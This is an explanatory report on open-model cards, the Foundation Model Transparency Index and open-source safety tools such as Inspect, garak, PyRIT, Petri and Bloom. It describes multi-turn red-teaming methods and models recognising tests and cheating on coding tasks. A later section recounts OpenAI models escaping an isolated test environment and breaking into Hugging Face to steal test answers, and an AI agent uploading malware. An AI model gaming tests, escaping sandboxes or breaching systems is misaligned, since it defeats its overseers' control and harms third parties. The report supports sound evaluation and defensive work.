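Documentation tends to get worse as people adapt a model. Laufer and colleagues report that adapted models have shorter cards than the models they came from, and that more of the text comes from templates or software. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent also had more similar descriptive labels than a parent and its child, possibly because fine-tuners use the same few programs, which produce the same few fields. Thin cards are a particular problem for fine-tuned models because the original card no longer reliably describes their behaviour.

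Cards also go out of date when the original developer changes a model. According to Mamirov and colleagues, developers rarely revise the documentation to reflect major updates and new safety measures, and many don't number versions consistently. Readers may then be unable to tell which version a test result describes.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Counts of model cards give a volunteer's weekend project the same weight as a company's main product. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assesses the largest developers more thoroughly, scoring 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their most important model. Of these, 34 concern the data, labour and computing used to build the model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use and effects after release. A company gets one point for each question it publishes enough information to answer.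 Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time, and the companies could then respond.

Companies averaged 41 out of 100 for transparency in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

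Five of the companies released their model's weights: IBM, AI21 Labs, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba. They scored 50 on average, compared with about 35 for the eight closed developers, and also had a higher average in each of the three groups of questions. Most of the difference comes from IBM, and without it the open average falls to 39. Open developers also got a point for releasing the weights. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scored 32, below the closed median of 37, so releasing a model is evidently no sign that a company will answer questions about it.

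The developers of the most widely used open models score especially poorly on risk in the index. Alibaba got none of the five points for risks or the five for measures to reduce them, and Meta got only one, for risks. Yet Meta's cards were among those with the most safety terms in Chae and colleagues' count. The count covers many Meta models and the index covers only Llama 4, but the contrast is still a good reason not to judge a company by how many safety terms its cards contain.

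Outsiders can check little of what the companies publish, even where the scores are better. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Outsiders could repeat only IBM's risk tests. None of the 13 disclosed how much of the test material was also in the training data, an overlap that can inflate test results.

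The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the fall doesn't reliably measure the change in transparency because the researchers also changed the questions. Of the 100 questions in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were altered versions of earlier ones and nine were the same. Some had become stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by clearly describing several things its model could do, but it now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for.

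Separate evidence indicates that the decline is real, but not how large it is. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

The scores partly reflect how much work each company put into the exercise. Companies that submitted their own reports scored considerably higher than those, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, for which the researchers had to search for information. Contact with the companies after the first round of scoring raised scores by almost ten points on average. Taking part might have gained DeepSeek a few points, but it would hardly have closed the 63-point gap with IBM.

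The 2025 edition of the index, published that December, appears to be the latest. In 2026, Partnership on AI, a non-profit, published a different assessment of 13 developers. It covers how they share information about the use of their models, support research on social effects and report incidents, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). This assessment is useful for following a model after release, but it can't be used to update the index.

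### Why developers leave things out

For *Navigating Uncertainties* (2026), Tang, Li and colleagues interviewed 17 developers in the United States and Europe who had published generative models on open platforms. The developers gave several better reasons for thin model cards than laziness, though laziness may explain some.

Some doubted that anyone reads the safety sections. One academic had written at length about ethical considerations and never received a comment on bias or limitations. A developer of story-writing models said that his users skip the documentation and ask him questions on Discord. It's understandable that volunteers would spend their time on other things, but low interest is a poor reason to leave out a warning, since the few people who need it may need it badly.

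Others didn't know how to measure the risks. One developer said that, given a choice, he would document whatever was easiest to quantify. He thought reliability was suitable because good measures of it exist, but that bias and toxicity were far too hard because they vary between cultures. Another tested his model for bias with FairFace, a well-known set of face images, because it was easy to run and other developers used it. He didn't test for made-up answers because he rarely saw companies publish such results. This helps explain why model cards so often include architecture and benchmark scores, and why their safety tests are so superficial. It also means that a free, simple and widely used test can change what developers report.

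Standard tests may not suit the model either. The developer of the story-writing model left benchmark scores out of his card because they measure things like mathematics, and he knew of no good benchmark for stories. His omission seems more honest than listing irrelevant scores.

Legal and commercial worries also led developers to leave information out of their model cards. One developer had used copyrighted material and feared trouble if he distributed the dataset, and similar concerns led some to disclose less about their data. Another said that full disclosure could help competitors build the same product. A third, asked why his card didn't list limitations, replied, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". A developer at a start-up admitted that tests for bias and made-up answers were probably possible, but his company wanted to publish efficiency figures first. Better templates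 won't persuade these developers to disclose more, because their omissions are deliberate.

Developers disagreed about who was responsible for checking a model. One saw no need to report bias in a model built from public data, since anyone could examine the data, and assumed that someone else was probably doing so. Another's documentation advised users to test the model again for their own purpose. This is sensible, but the model goes untested if the developer leaves testing to users and they rely on the developer.

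Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each reason is, and people who agree to talk about documentation probably care about it more than most. Still, their accounts are consistent with the larger counts. One developer's card had a good section on bias and risks because his organisation's ethics team had helped to write it and had done red teaming. He said it was the only section that the developers hadn't written. Such help may explain why safety content depends more on the company than on the number of downloads. In an internal Hugging Face study cited by Chakraborti and colleagues, people similarly found the section on risks the longest and hardest part of the card to complete.

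### Could software write the missing parts?

A language model can write a model card in seconds, and researchers have already built systems that do this. Whether this would help depends on why the information is missing.

Software can help most when a developer has published the facts somewhere else. While working on the index, Wan and colleagues built an AI agent to search for information about six companies that had not submitted reports, and compared its findings with those of their own team. On average, the agent found relevant information that the team had missed for 13 of the 100 questions per company, while the team found more than the agent on eight. The agent was best at collecting facts scattered over many web pages, and worse at questions about data and computing, which required careful reading of a few long documents. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant,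 so experts still had to check its answers. The agent ran on Claude 4, a model from 2025, and a current model would probably do better.

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used a free tool to generate AI bills of materials from public information about 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. Every bill of materials had the required fields, such as those that identify the model, but the fields for limitations, safety risks and environmental impact were often empty or poorly filled.

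Some of the information may have been in the cards under headings the tool didn't recognise, since the cards used 97 names for instructions on use. Better software would recover it. The rest was missing from the cards themselves, and the researchers deliberately left those fields blank so they could count the gaps. Completeness scores can therefore mislead, because a list can be correctly formatted and still have nothing in the fields that matter for safety.

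Software can also check cards cheaply. Mamirov and colleagues had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models and took the majority verdict, for less than $3 in total. At that price, a repository could grade every popular card and show developers what is missing. But the grades depend heavily on the questions, so a single score can mislead a buyer about how much a company discloses. xAI, the developer of Grok, met about 80% of the requirements in this scheme, which gives most weight to safety, but scored 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, which has many more questions about data, computing and use. The two assessments also covered different versions of Grok.

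Some of the developers Tang and colleagues interviewed left out safety tests because they didn't know how to run them. A repository could help by running a few standard tests when someone uploads a model and adding the scores to the card. Somebody would have to pay for the computing, and standard tests would still miss the problems of a specialised model, such as one that writes stories. But for the thousands of fine-tuned models with no safety results, even a basic comparison with the parent model would be an improvement.

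Using a language model to write a model card's limitations section would probably leave readers worse off. The language model can imitate the usual contents of such sections, so it can produce a convincing paragraph about possible bias and errors for a model that nobody has tested. The card would look improved in a keyword search, but an empty section at least shows readers that information is missing.

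An automatically generated model card should cite a source for each statement and leave a field blank when there is no source. For facts that only the developer knows, such as what it removed from the training data, the software can do little more than prompt the developer for an answer. Hugging Face could ask everyone who uploads a model a few such questions and publish "the developer did not answer" for any they skip.

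## What do open-source safety tools do?

Anyone who has an open model can run many of the tests missing from its model card, and most of the software for this is free. The tools do quite different jobs, and a good result from one is little evidence about the problems another is designed to find.

| Kind of tool | Examples | What the user supplies | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | Inspect | A model and a fixed set of tasks | A score and a record of every answer |
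| Automated red teaming | garak, PyRIT, Petri, Bloom | A model and a weakness to look for | Conversations in which the model failed |
| Fairness or explanation toolkit | AI Fairness 360, Fairlearn, SHAP | A model's decisions and facts about the people concerned | Gaps between groups, or the facts that swayed a decision |
| Guard model | Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | A message and a content policy | A verdict on that message |
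| File safety | safetensors, malware scanners, signatures | A model file | A safer way to open it, a warning, or proof of who signed it |

### Following one test through Inspect

Inspect is an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Each test has a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is a table of questions, each with the right answer or instructions for marking. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer marks it.

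The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* guide includes an example that tests whether a model can keep track of what people know. In one question, Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model has to say where Hannah will look for the sweater, and the dataset gives "pantry" as the answer.

The solver in this example tells the model to reason step by step, collects an answer, and then asks the model to criticise and improve that answer. A simpler solver would just send the question. A more elaborate one might give the model a web browser and let it work for many turns, running any code it writes in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer.

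The model in the example answers in full sentences, so the scorer is another language model, which compares the answer with "pantry". Inspect saves the questions, answers and marks in a log. The log is the most useful part for an outsider, who can check whether the scorer marked the answers sensibly. To run the same test on a different model, the user changes only the model's name in the command.

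The score depends on both the model and the solver. If the model criticised its own answers during the test but a company's product sends it plain questions, the score will probably be too high for that product.

Inspect Evals is a free collection of ready-made tests, so users don't have to write their own. According to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* page, outsiders can help by listing a test of their own in a public register, or by reporting a faulty test and uploading logs that show the fault. Only contributors the maintainers approved in advance can change the code directly.

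### What 15 failures in 100 can show

Suppose a fine-tuner gives Inspect a dataset of 100 harmful requests and sets the scorer to mark whether the model complied or refused. The model complies with 15, a compliance rate of 15%. Another 100 requests of the same kind would probably give a slightly different rate, and a confidence interval shows how much the rate could vary by chance.

The usual shortcut starts with the standard error, which is the square root of 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 100, or about 0.036. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 7 percentage points, and an interval from 8% to 22%. The shortcut is slightly off for small samples and for rates near zero, so statisticians often prefer the Wilson interval:

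(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of requests (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The formula becomes (0.150 + 0.019 ± 0.073) ÷ 1.038, which gives about 9% to 23%. If testers drew many samples of 100 requests and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate.

That range is wide for a safety decision, but with 150 failures in 1,000 requests, it narrows to about 13% to 17%. Even a model that refuses all 100 requests could have a true compliance rate of almost 4%.

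The same uncertainty affects comparisons. If the parent model complied with 15 of 100 requests and the fine-tuned version with 22 of another 100, the difference is 7 points with a margin of error of almost 11, so the fine-tuning may have had no effect. The fine-tuner would learn more by giving both models the same requests and counting those that only one model complied with.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. It assumes that the 100 requests are a representative sample of the ones that matter, and a dataset with ten requests in ten wordings each contains much less information than 100 distinct requests would. It also assumes that the scorer classifies every response correctly. If the model complied with 11 requests and the scorer mistook one refusal in twenty for compliance, the result would still be about 15.

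### Probes and detectors in garak

Red teaming tools automate part of the search for a model's weaknesses. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool modelled on Nmap, a program that finds what is on a computer network by sending signals and analysing the replies.

A probe in garak sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure, and a detector checks the answers for signs of it. garak's *Key Concepts and Classes* lists the parts that connect them. A generator passes each prompt to the model and returns the answer. An evaluator turns the detector's results into passes and failures, and a harness runs the whole process. By default, each probe lists the detectors that should check its answers.

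One probe and its detector test whether a model recommends software packages that don't exist, as language models sometimes do. A criminal can publish malware under an invented package's name and wait for people to install it. The probe sends the model requests for programming help, and the detector looks up each recommended package in a public catalogue and records a failure if the package is missing.

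This detector can be reliable because it can check the answer against the catalogue. Other detectors search the answer for particular words, and Derczynski and colleagues admit that such a detector recognises only one known problem and misses new ones. For toxic or misleading text, garak uses trained classifiers, which handle different wordings better but also make mistakes.

At the end, the user gets a full log, a list of the prompts that caused failures, and a summary page with the worst results first. The page can group results by any of several published lists of risks, and the choice of list changes the headline figures, so two companies could run identical tests and publish different-looking summaries. A clean report means that the test prompts caused no failure that the detectors could recognise. It doesn't rule out failures in longer conversations or untested languages.

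### How PyRIT uses one model to question another

Many of garak's probes follow a fixed list, although some adapt to the model's answers. PyRIT, a free framework from Microsoft, puts more emphasis on conversations that develop over several messages. Users can swap its parts, which Microsoft compares to Lego bricks. The user chooses a target system to test and a goal, such as getting a customer service bot to reveal another customer's address. Converters can change the form of a message, for example by translating it or turning it into a document.

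For a longer conversation, PyRIT can have a second language model write the messages. The target replies, and a scorer, which may be a third model, checks whether the conversation has reached the goal. If it hasn't, the second model gets this feedback and writes another message. PyRIT stores the messages and scores in a database, so the team can later find exactly where the target failed.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a paper by Microsoft's red team, reports that the team used PyRIT to move from fully manual red teaming to red teaming supported by automation. Automation saves time and makes it easier to repeat tests. Repetition is useful because a language model can answer the same message differently each time, so one refusal doesn't show that it will always refuse.

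Repetition also makes the results easy to misread. If a model fails on 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A report that the red team "succeeded" could describe either figure. Readers need the 2% to judge the risk from a single request and the 64% to judge the risk from a persistent attacker, so a useful report gives the number of attempts as well as the result.

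### Petri and Bloom

Petri automates even more of the work, because a model also writes the situation. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 to look for tendencies such as deception and flattery. A tester picks a built-in scenario or describes a new one in a short paragraph. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* gives the example of a built-in scenario about flattering a user during a manic episode. From the scenario, an auditor model creates a simulated user, writes instructions for the model being tested and holds a conversation with it of up to 30 turns. The auditor also simulates any tools that the tested model tries to use, and can go back to an earlier point and take the conversation in another direction.

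A judge model then reads the conversation, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 behaviours, and explains its scores in writing, citing particular messages. Petri has more than 170 scenarios, and running all of them takes a few hours and a fair amount of money. It runs on Inspect, so users can read the conversations in Inspect's viewer.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that also works on Inspect. Anthropic explained that others could see the results as neutral if the tool was independent of any AI company. The change is sensible because Anthropic had been using Petri to compare its own models with its competitors'. But the user still has to choose a judge model, which may not be neutral even if the tool's owner is. The example command in Meridian's guide uses Anthropic's Claude models as both auditor and judge.

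One precaution is to use several judges. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic ran 181 scenarios with two auditor models, one of its own and one from OpenAI, which gave 362 conversations for each model tested. Judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI then scored every conversation. Anthropic still warned that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The average depends on how many scenarios give a model an opportunity to misbehave, and that number is largely arbitrary, so an average deception score of 2 out of 10 doesn't mean that a model deceives a fifth of its users.

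Petri is best for discovering that a behaviour exists. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a companion tool for measuring how often it occurs. The user describes one behaviour, and a model studies the description, writes many scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, and plays them out with the target model. A judge then scores each conversation from 1 to 10. Bloom's main result, the elicitation rate, is the share of conversations that score at least 7.

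To test Bloom, Gupta and colleagues secretly instructed ordinary models to behave oddly in ten ways. Bloom clearly separated the altered models from the ordinary ones for nine of the ten. The exception was self-promotion. The researchers read those conversations and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. They also scored 40 conversations by hand. The best judge model, Claude Opus 4.1, ranked them similarly, with a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

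This is good evidence that Bloom can detect obvious behaviour, although 40 conversations is a small sample and the team had improved the judge's instructions by studying Claude's mistakes. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b did less well as a judge, a drawback for anyone who wants to run the whole test on their own computers.

Results also depend on which model asks the questions. One altered model had instructions to become increasingly peppy during a conversation. Its average score was about six points higher than the ordinary model's when Claude Opus 4.1 asked the questions, but only about one point higher when GPT-5 did. A low elicitation rate can therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the questioner failed to draw out the behavior. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their settings with every result, since a rate is close to meaningless without them.

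### When the model recognises the test

A capable model may recognise that a simulated conversation is a test and behave better than it would with real users. Tests that use fixed questions share this weakness to some extent. Anthropic tried to reduce such recognition in Petri by rewriting the scenarios and adding a filter that makes the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, the two changes cut the rate of recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. Anthropic could count only cases where a model stated in its reasoning that it was in a test, so the effect on unstated recognition is unknown.

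*Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) examined Petri conversations that test whether a model will cheat on programming tasks. Petri scored 4.6% on the paper's measure of how often such conversations pass for real ones. The score rose to 32.8% when the researchers gave the auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products. The rate of cheating didn't change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the older results, at least for this behaviour.

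Petri now has an add-on called Dish that runs its tests with a product's real instructions and software. A company that builds on an open model has both and should probably test with them, but outside testers usually don't have access to them.

### Calculating fairness by hand

Fairness toolkits analyze decisions about people. IBM started AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft started Fairlearn, and both are free Python libraries. The user supplies the model's decisions, each person's group and, for some measures, the correct decisions. For example, an employer that uses an open model to choose which of 200 applicants to interview would supply the model's choices, each applicant's group and, for those measures, recruiters' separate judgments of who is qualified.

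| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Invited | 72 (60%) | 36 (45%) |
| Qualified applicants invited | 60 of 75 (80%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Unqualified applicants invited | 12 of 45 (27%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |

The simplest measure compares the share of applicants invited in each group. Fairlearn subtracts the lowest rate from the highest, 0.60 − 0.45, and reports a "demographic parity difference" of 0.15. AI Fairness 360 subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the other group's, so it reports −0.15 for the same data. It can also divide the rates, 0.45 ÷ 0.60, to give a ratio of 0.75. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination in hiring.

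But qualified applicants have an 80% chance of an invitation in either group. On this measure, known as equal opportunity, the difference between the groups is zero and the model looks fair. It looks unfair again when the employer compares unqualified applicants, because those in group A are much more likely to be invited.

All these calculations are correct, but the toolkit doesn't show which one should matter to the employer, and an employer can publish the most flattering. The results also depend on the recruiters' judgements. If the recruiters underrated people in group B, some of the 40 applicants they judged unqualified in that group were qualified, and the reassuring 80% is wrong.

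These toolkits suit models that make one clear decision about each person. They are harder to use with a chatbot, because someone first has to turn its conversations into decisions that a program can count. Testers may still be able to check a narrow task, for example by asking the chatbot to rank the same application under different names.

Explanation toolkits are meant to show why a model made a particular decision. SHAP, one of the best known, uses the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a result fairly among the things that contributed to it. Suppose the hiring model gives a score of 40 with no information about an applicant, 60 with only their experience, 50 with only their postcode, and 80 with both. Experience adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes after the postcode, so its Shapley value is the average, 25. The postcode adds 10 or 20 points, so its value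 is 15. The two values add up to the 40-point difference between the scores of 40 and 80.

The employer learns that the postcode affects the score, which matters because a postcode can reveal a person's ethnicity or income. The numbers don't show whether using the postcode is justified. With thousands of inputs, the software can't try every combination, so it estimates the values. When two facts usually occur together, such as a postcode and a school, how the software divides credit between them depends partly on how it simulates a fact being missing.

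### Guard models

Evaluation, red teaming and fairness tools examine a model before or between uses. A guard model checks users' messages and the model's answers while people are using the product. If it finds a violation, the product can block the message, give a standard refusal or alert staff.

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta trained to classify text against a list of hazards, such as violent crime and self-harm. It takes the list and a conversation as input and outputs "safe" or "unsafe", adding a code for the hazard in unsafe text. An operator can remove a category from the list, which may suit a writing tool for crime novelists. The model is most dependable on the categories it learned in training.

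OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard checks messages against a policy that the operator writes. An online pharmacy, for example, could allow questions about doses and forbid advice on getting medicine without a prescription. The model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, so the pharmacy can read that reasoning when a verdict seems odd. The pharmacy can also change the policy without training a new model. However, the reasoning takes more time and computing power than a small classifier needs, which matters on a website with millions of messages.

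Tools that screen messages for harmful material can make many mistakes. Meta's 2025 model card for Llama Guard 4 reports that the model caught 69% of harmful material in the company's English tests and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless material. In other languages, it caught only 43% and wrongly flagged 3%. If a chatbot received 10,000 English messages, 100 of them harmful, a tool with the English error rates would catch 69 harmful messages, miss 31 and wrongly flag 1,089 harmless ones, so blocking every flagged message would annoy many customers who had done nothing wrong.

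OpenAI used a stricter measure in its 2025 technical report on gpt-oss-safeguard. It gave the model several policies at once and counted a result as correct only if the verdict was right under all of them. The larger version was correct about 46% of the time. That figure can't be compared with Meta's, since a model that gets most individual verdicts right can still get at least one wrong in each set. An operator that needs to know the error rate for its own policy has to label a few hundred of its own messages and test the guard on them.

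A guard model is a separate program, so anyone who downloads an open model can run it without one, and doing so takes no special skill. An operator may leave the guard out for innocent reasons, such as saving memory or avoiding false alarms, but a criminal can leave it out too. Guard models therefore help honest operators protect their users but do almost nothing to stop an operator who wants harmful answers.

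### Why opening a model file can be dangerous

Testing a model requires opening its file, and with some file formats, opening the file can infect a computer. Many older models use pickle, the Python language's built-in method for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which Python carries out when it opens the file. An attacker can add instructions to do something else, such as steal passwords. The model may still work normally, giving the victim no reason to suspect anything.

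Hugging Face created the safetensors format to remove this danger. A safetensors file begins with a short description of each block of weights, including its size and position, and the rest is numbers. The software reads the description and copies the numbers into memory without running any instructions from the file. This protects the computer unless the software that reads the file has a flaw, but it is not evidence that the model behaves safely. For example, a model trained to insert security holes into people's code can be stored in a valid safetensors file.

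The format also doesn't protect users from other files in the same repository. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter and had copied its model card almost word for word, so the card would have looked good even to a careful reader. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), a script that came with the model installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. The repository was among the most popular on Hugging Face at the time and had more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it.

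Some models need custom code to run, and Hugging Face's software normally asks users to allow it explicitly. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in the company's library for image-generating models that bypassed this safeguard and let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Users therefore need to keep the loading software up to date, and opening an unfamiliar model on an isolated machine is safer still.

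### Malware scans

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and dangerous instructions, and displays the results. Its scanners compare each file with known threats and suspicious patterns, so a warning is a good reason not to use the file. The lack of a warning is much weaker evidence that a file is safe. Heise's *Hugging Face* report describes two malicious models that the site's scanners did not flag. One scanner apparently failed to recognise that the file was a pickle.

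In November 2026, the security company JFrog found an AI agent uploading fake models to Hugging Face to steal passwords and keys. One of them contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories on the day of the first upload, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

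Estimates of how many models are unsafe or malicious differ enormously. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had examined more than four million and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them, or more than one in a hundred. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reported that in November a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found only five malicious ones.

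The two scans counted different things. A suspicious issue may be just an unusual instruction in an honest developer's pickle file, while the November count includes only files the researcher considered malicious. The November count also covers a single day, after Hugging Face had removed the repositories others had found, and the researcher could have missed some malicious files. A randomly chosen model probably poses very little risk to an ordinary user, but people don't choose models at random, and the fake Privacy Filter attracted users because it looked like something they wanted. The five models in the November scan had 2,428 downloads in total, and a copy of one was still available on another site, Ollama, after Hugging Face had disabled the original.

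### What a signature proves

A cryptographic signature could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter. To sign a model, the developer's software calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the model's files. Changing a single weight changes the hash. The software then signs the hash with a private key that only the developer has. A user's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

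If the signature check succeeds, the files are exactly the ones signed with the private key. An impostor can copy OpenAI's model card but can't produce OpenAI's signature without stealing its private key. This works only if the developer signs its releases, the user has the right public key, and someone runs the check.

A valid signature doesn't show that a model is safe or that its card is accurate. A developer can sign a badly tested model, or one with a hidden fault. The signature also stops being valid when someone fine-tunes or compresses the model, because that changes the files. The person who changed it has to sign the new version, and users have to decide whether to trust that person too.

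### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Signatures matter most when users can't be sure the repository itself is secure. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the agent used a malicious dataset to run code on a computer that processes uploads. It then collected passwords and keys and spread to several groups of machines over a weekend. The company's records of the attack contained more than 17,000 events.

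Five days after this disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. The company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. It had made them less likely to refuse such work and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking. The models were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in software there and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

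OpenAI had a legitimate reason for leaving out its guards, since it wanted to measure the most the models could do. But without guards, much depends on the remaining barriers. A guard's false alarms can also hinder the people investigating an attack. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with closed models from commercial providers, the providers' safeguards blocked them because the records were full of real attack commands. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China, on their own machines, which also meant that no stolen passwords left the company.

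Hugging Face reported that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps, and that its published software was clean. It was still working out whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data. The company had detailed records to support its statement about public models, but people who had downloaded a model that weekend had to take its word. They could have checked the files themselves if the model's developer had signed them with a key that Hugging Face doesn't hold.

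## How do outsiders test an open model?

Public weights let outsiders repeat a test on exactly the same model, fine-tune a copy and study its internal workings. Some of the largest tests only involve sending messages to a model, so organisers can give open and closed models the same tasks.

### What testers can do with the weights

Outsiders may be unable to repeat a test of a closed model, because the company can change or withdraw the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test on recognising prime numbers, in which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can check the GPT-3.5 results now, because neither version of that model is still available.

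A downloaded copy of an open model doesn't change. If a tester reports that the model complied with 15 of 100 harmful requests, a sceptic can send those requests to the same weights years later. Michaelov and colleagues still advise testers to record where and when they downloaded the model and to keep a copy if they can, because developers sometimes replace or remove files. Testers should also report their hardware, software and any compression, because these can affect the model's answers.

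Outsiders who have a model's weights can also test it without the product built around it. A closed chatbot may add hidden instructions, search the web and filter its answers, so an outsider who gets a refusal can't tell whether it came from the model or from a filter.

A closed chatbot usually returns only text, but a tester who has a model's weights can also compute the probability of each possible next word. If the model refuses every request in a short test, the tester can check how likely each answer was to start with a refusal, and might notice a weakness before the model fails. This is only a rough guide, because a model can start by refusing and then help anyway.

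For *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University reviewed about 550 papers that mentioned one of eight families of open models, such as Llama, to learn what researchers do with weights. The research in 258 of these papers required the weights. Researchers fine-tuned a model in 67% of those 258 papers, examined a model's internals in 27% and compressed a model in 27%. In 137 papers that used closed models, researchers did little except send prompts and study the answers.

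Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models but limit the methods and reveal little about the process. A researcher who wants to know which training data weakened a model's refusals usually needs an open model.

The percentages don't show how common each activity is in AI research, because the Georgetown team left out papers that only sent prompts to open models, which is how most safety tests work. The study is more useful for its examples of what else researchers can do. In one paper, researchers edited individual layers of a model and found that even a small change in one layer could produce harmful answers about biotechnology or finance. Another paper used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. Such work helps developers find weaknesses, but an attacker with the same weights can do it too.

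The weights alone may not explain a fault, and none of the eight families came with its original training data.

### Rerunning a developer's scores

Outsiders can check a developer's claims most directly by repeating the developer's own tests. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, released Reflection 70B and called it the best open-source model in the world. It was a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B that Shumer said he had fine-tuned to notice and correct its own mistakes. His published scores were higher than those of leading closed models on several tests.

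People who downloaded the model got much lower scores. Within days, an independent benchmarking company found that the model did worse than the Llama model it was supposed to improve on. Users who compared the weights thought the model looked like an adapted version of the older Llama 3.

Shumer said something had gone wrong with the upload and gave some testers access to a version on a private server. That version did better, but outsiders could not inspect it. Some users suspected the server was passing their questions to another company's model, but they could not tell from the answers alone.

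In October, the founder of Glaive, which had supplied the training data, published an account of the failure, along with new weights and code for repeating the tests. He had found an error in the original scoring code that inflated some results. On one mathematics test, the score fell from about 80% to about 71%.

Because the weights were public, the problem was obvious within days. If Shumer had offered only the private server, outsiders would have been testing a system he could change at any time, and they might have blamed their own methods for small differences in results. The episode is also a reason for testers to compare the files' hashes to confirm whether they tested the same weights.

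Outsiders checked Reflection 70B this closely because the claim about it was extraordinary. If a volunteer exaggerates a sentiment model's accuracy by five points, probably no one will challenge the figure. Kadasi and colleagues needed a research project to expose such exaggeration. Safety claims are harder to check than mathematics scores because few developers publish the requests and scoring instructions they used.

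### Reporting a flaw

A tester who finds a problem has to tell someone who can act on it. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 people looked for flaws in OLMo, an open-source model from the Allen Institute for AI. *To Err is AI* (2024), the organisers' account, describes how participants wrote evaluations of the model and a panel from OLMo's safety programme judged whether the results called for a change to the model's documentation. Participants won cash prizes if they showed that users needed clearer information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards.

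A failure that contradicts the model card seems a better basis for a prize than a single shocking answer. Any language model will occasionally give a bad answer, and users mainly need to know about failures that its documentation wouldn't lead them to expect. Poor answers in Finnish are no surprise if the card says that the model is only for English. But the card is wrong if it says that the model refuses requests for malware and a tester shows that it complies with 30 of 100 such requests.

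Changing the documentation also suits an open model because the institute can correct a model card immediately, whereas training a better model takes longer and doesn't change the copies people already have. But those people may not see the corrected card. Another weakness is that the panel represented the developer, so it was judging its own organisation's documentation.

There are now several channels for reporting problems, but none covers every case. Most models on Hugging Face have a public discussion page, which is suitable for reporting a wrong benchmark score but not a flaw that others could exploit. Large developers accept private reports, and some pay for them. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for new flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. The public AI Incident Database records cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did, so it is most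 useful after something has gone wrong.

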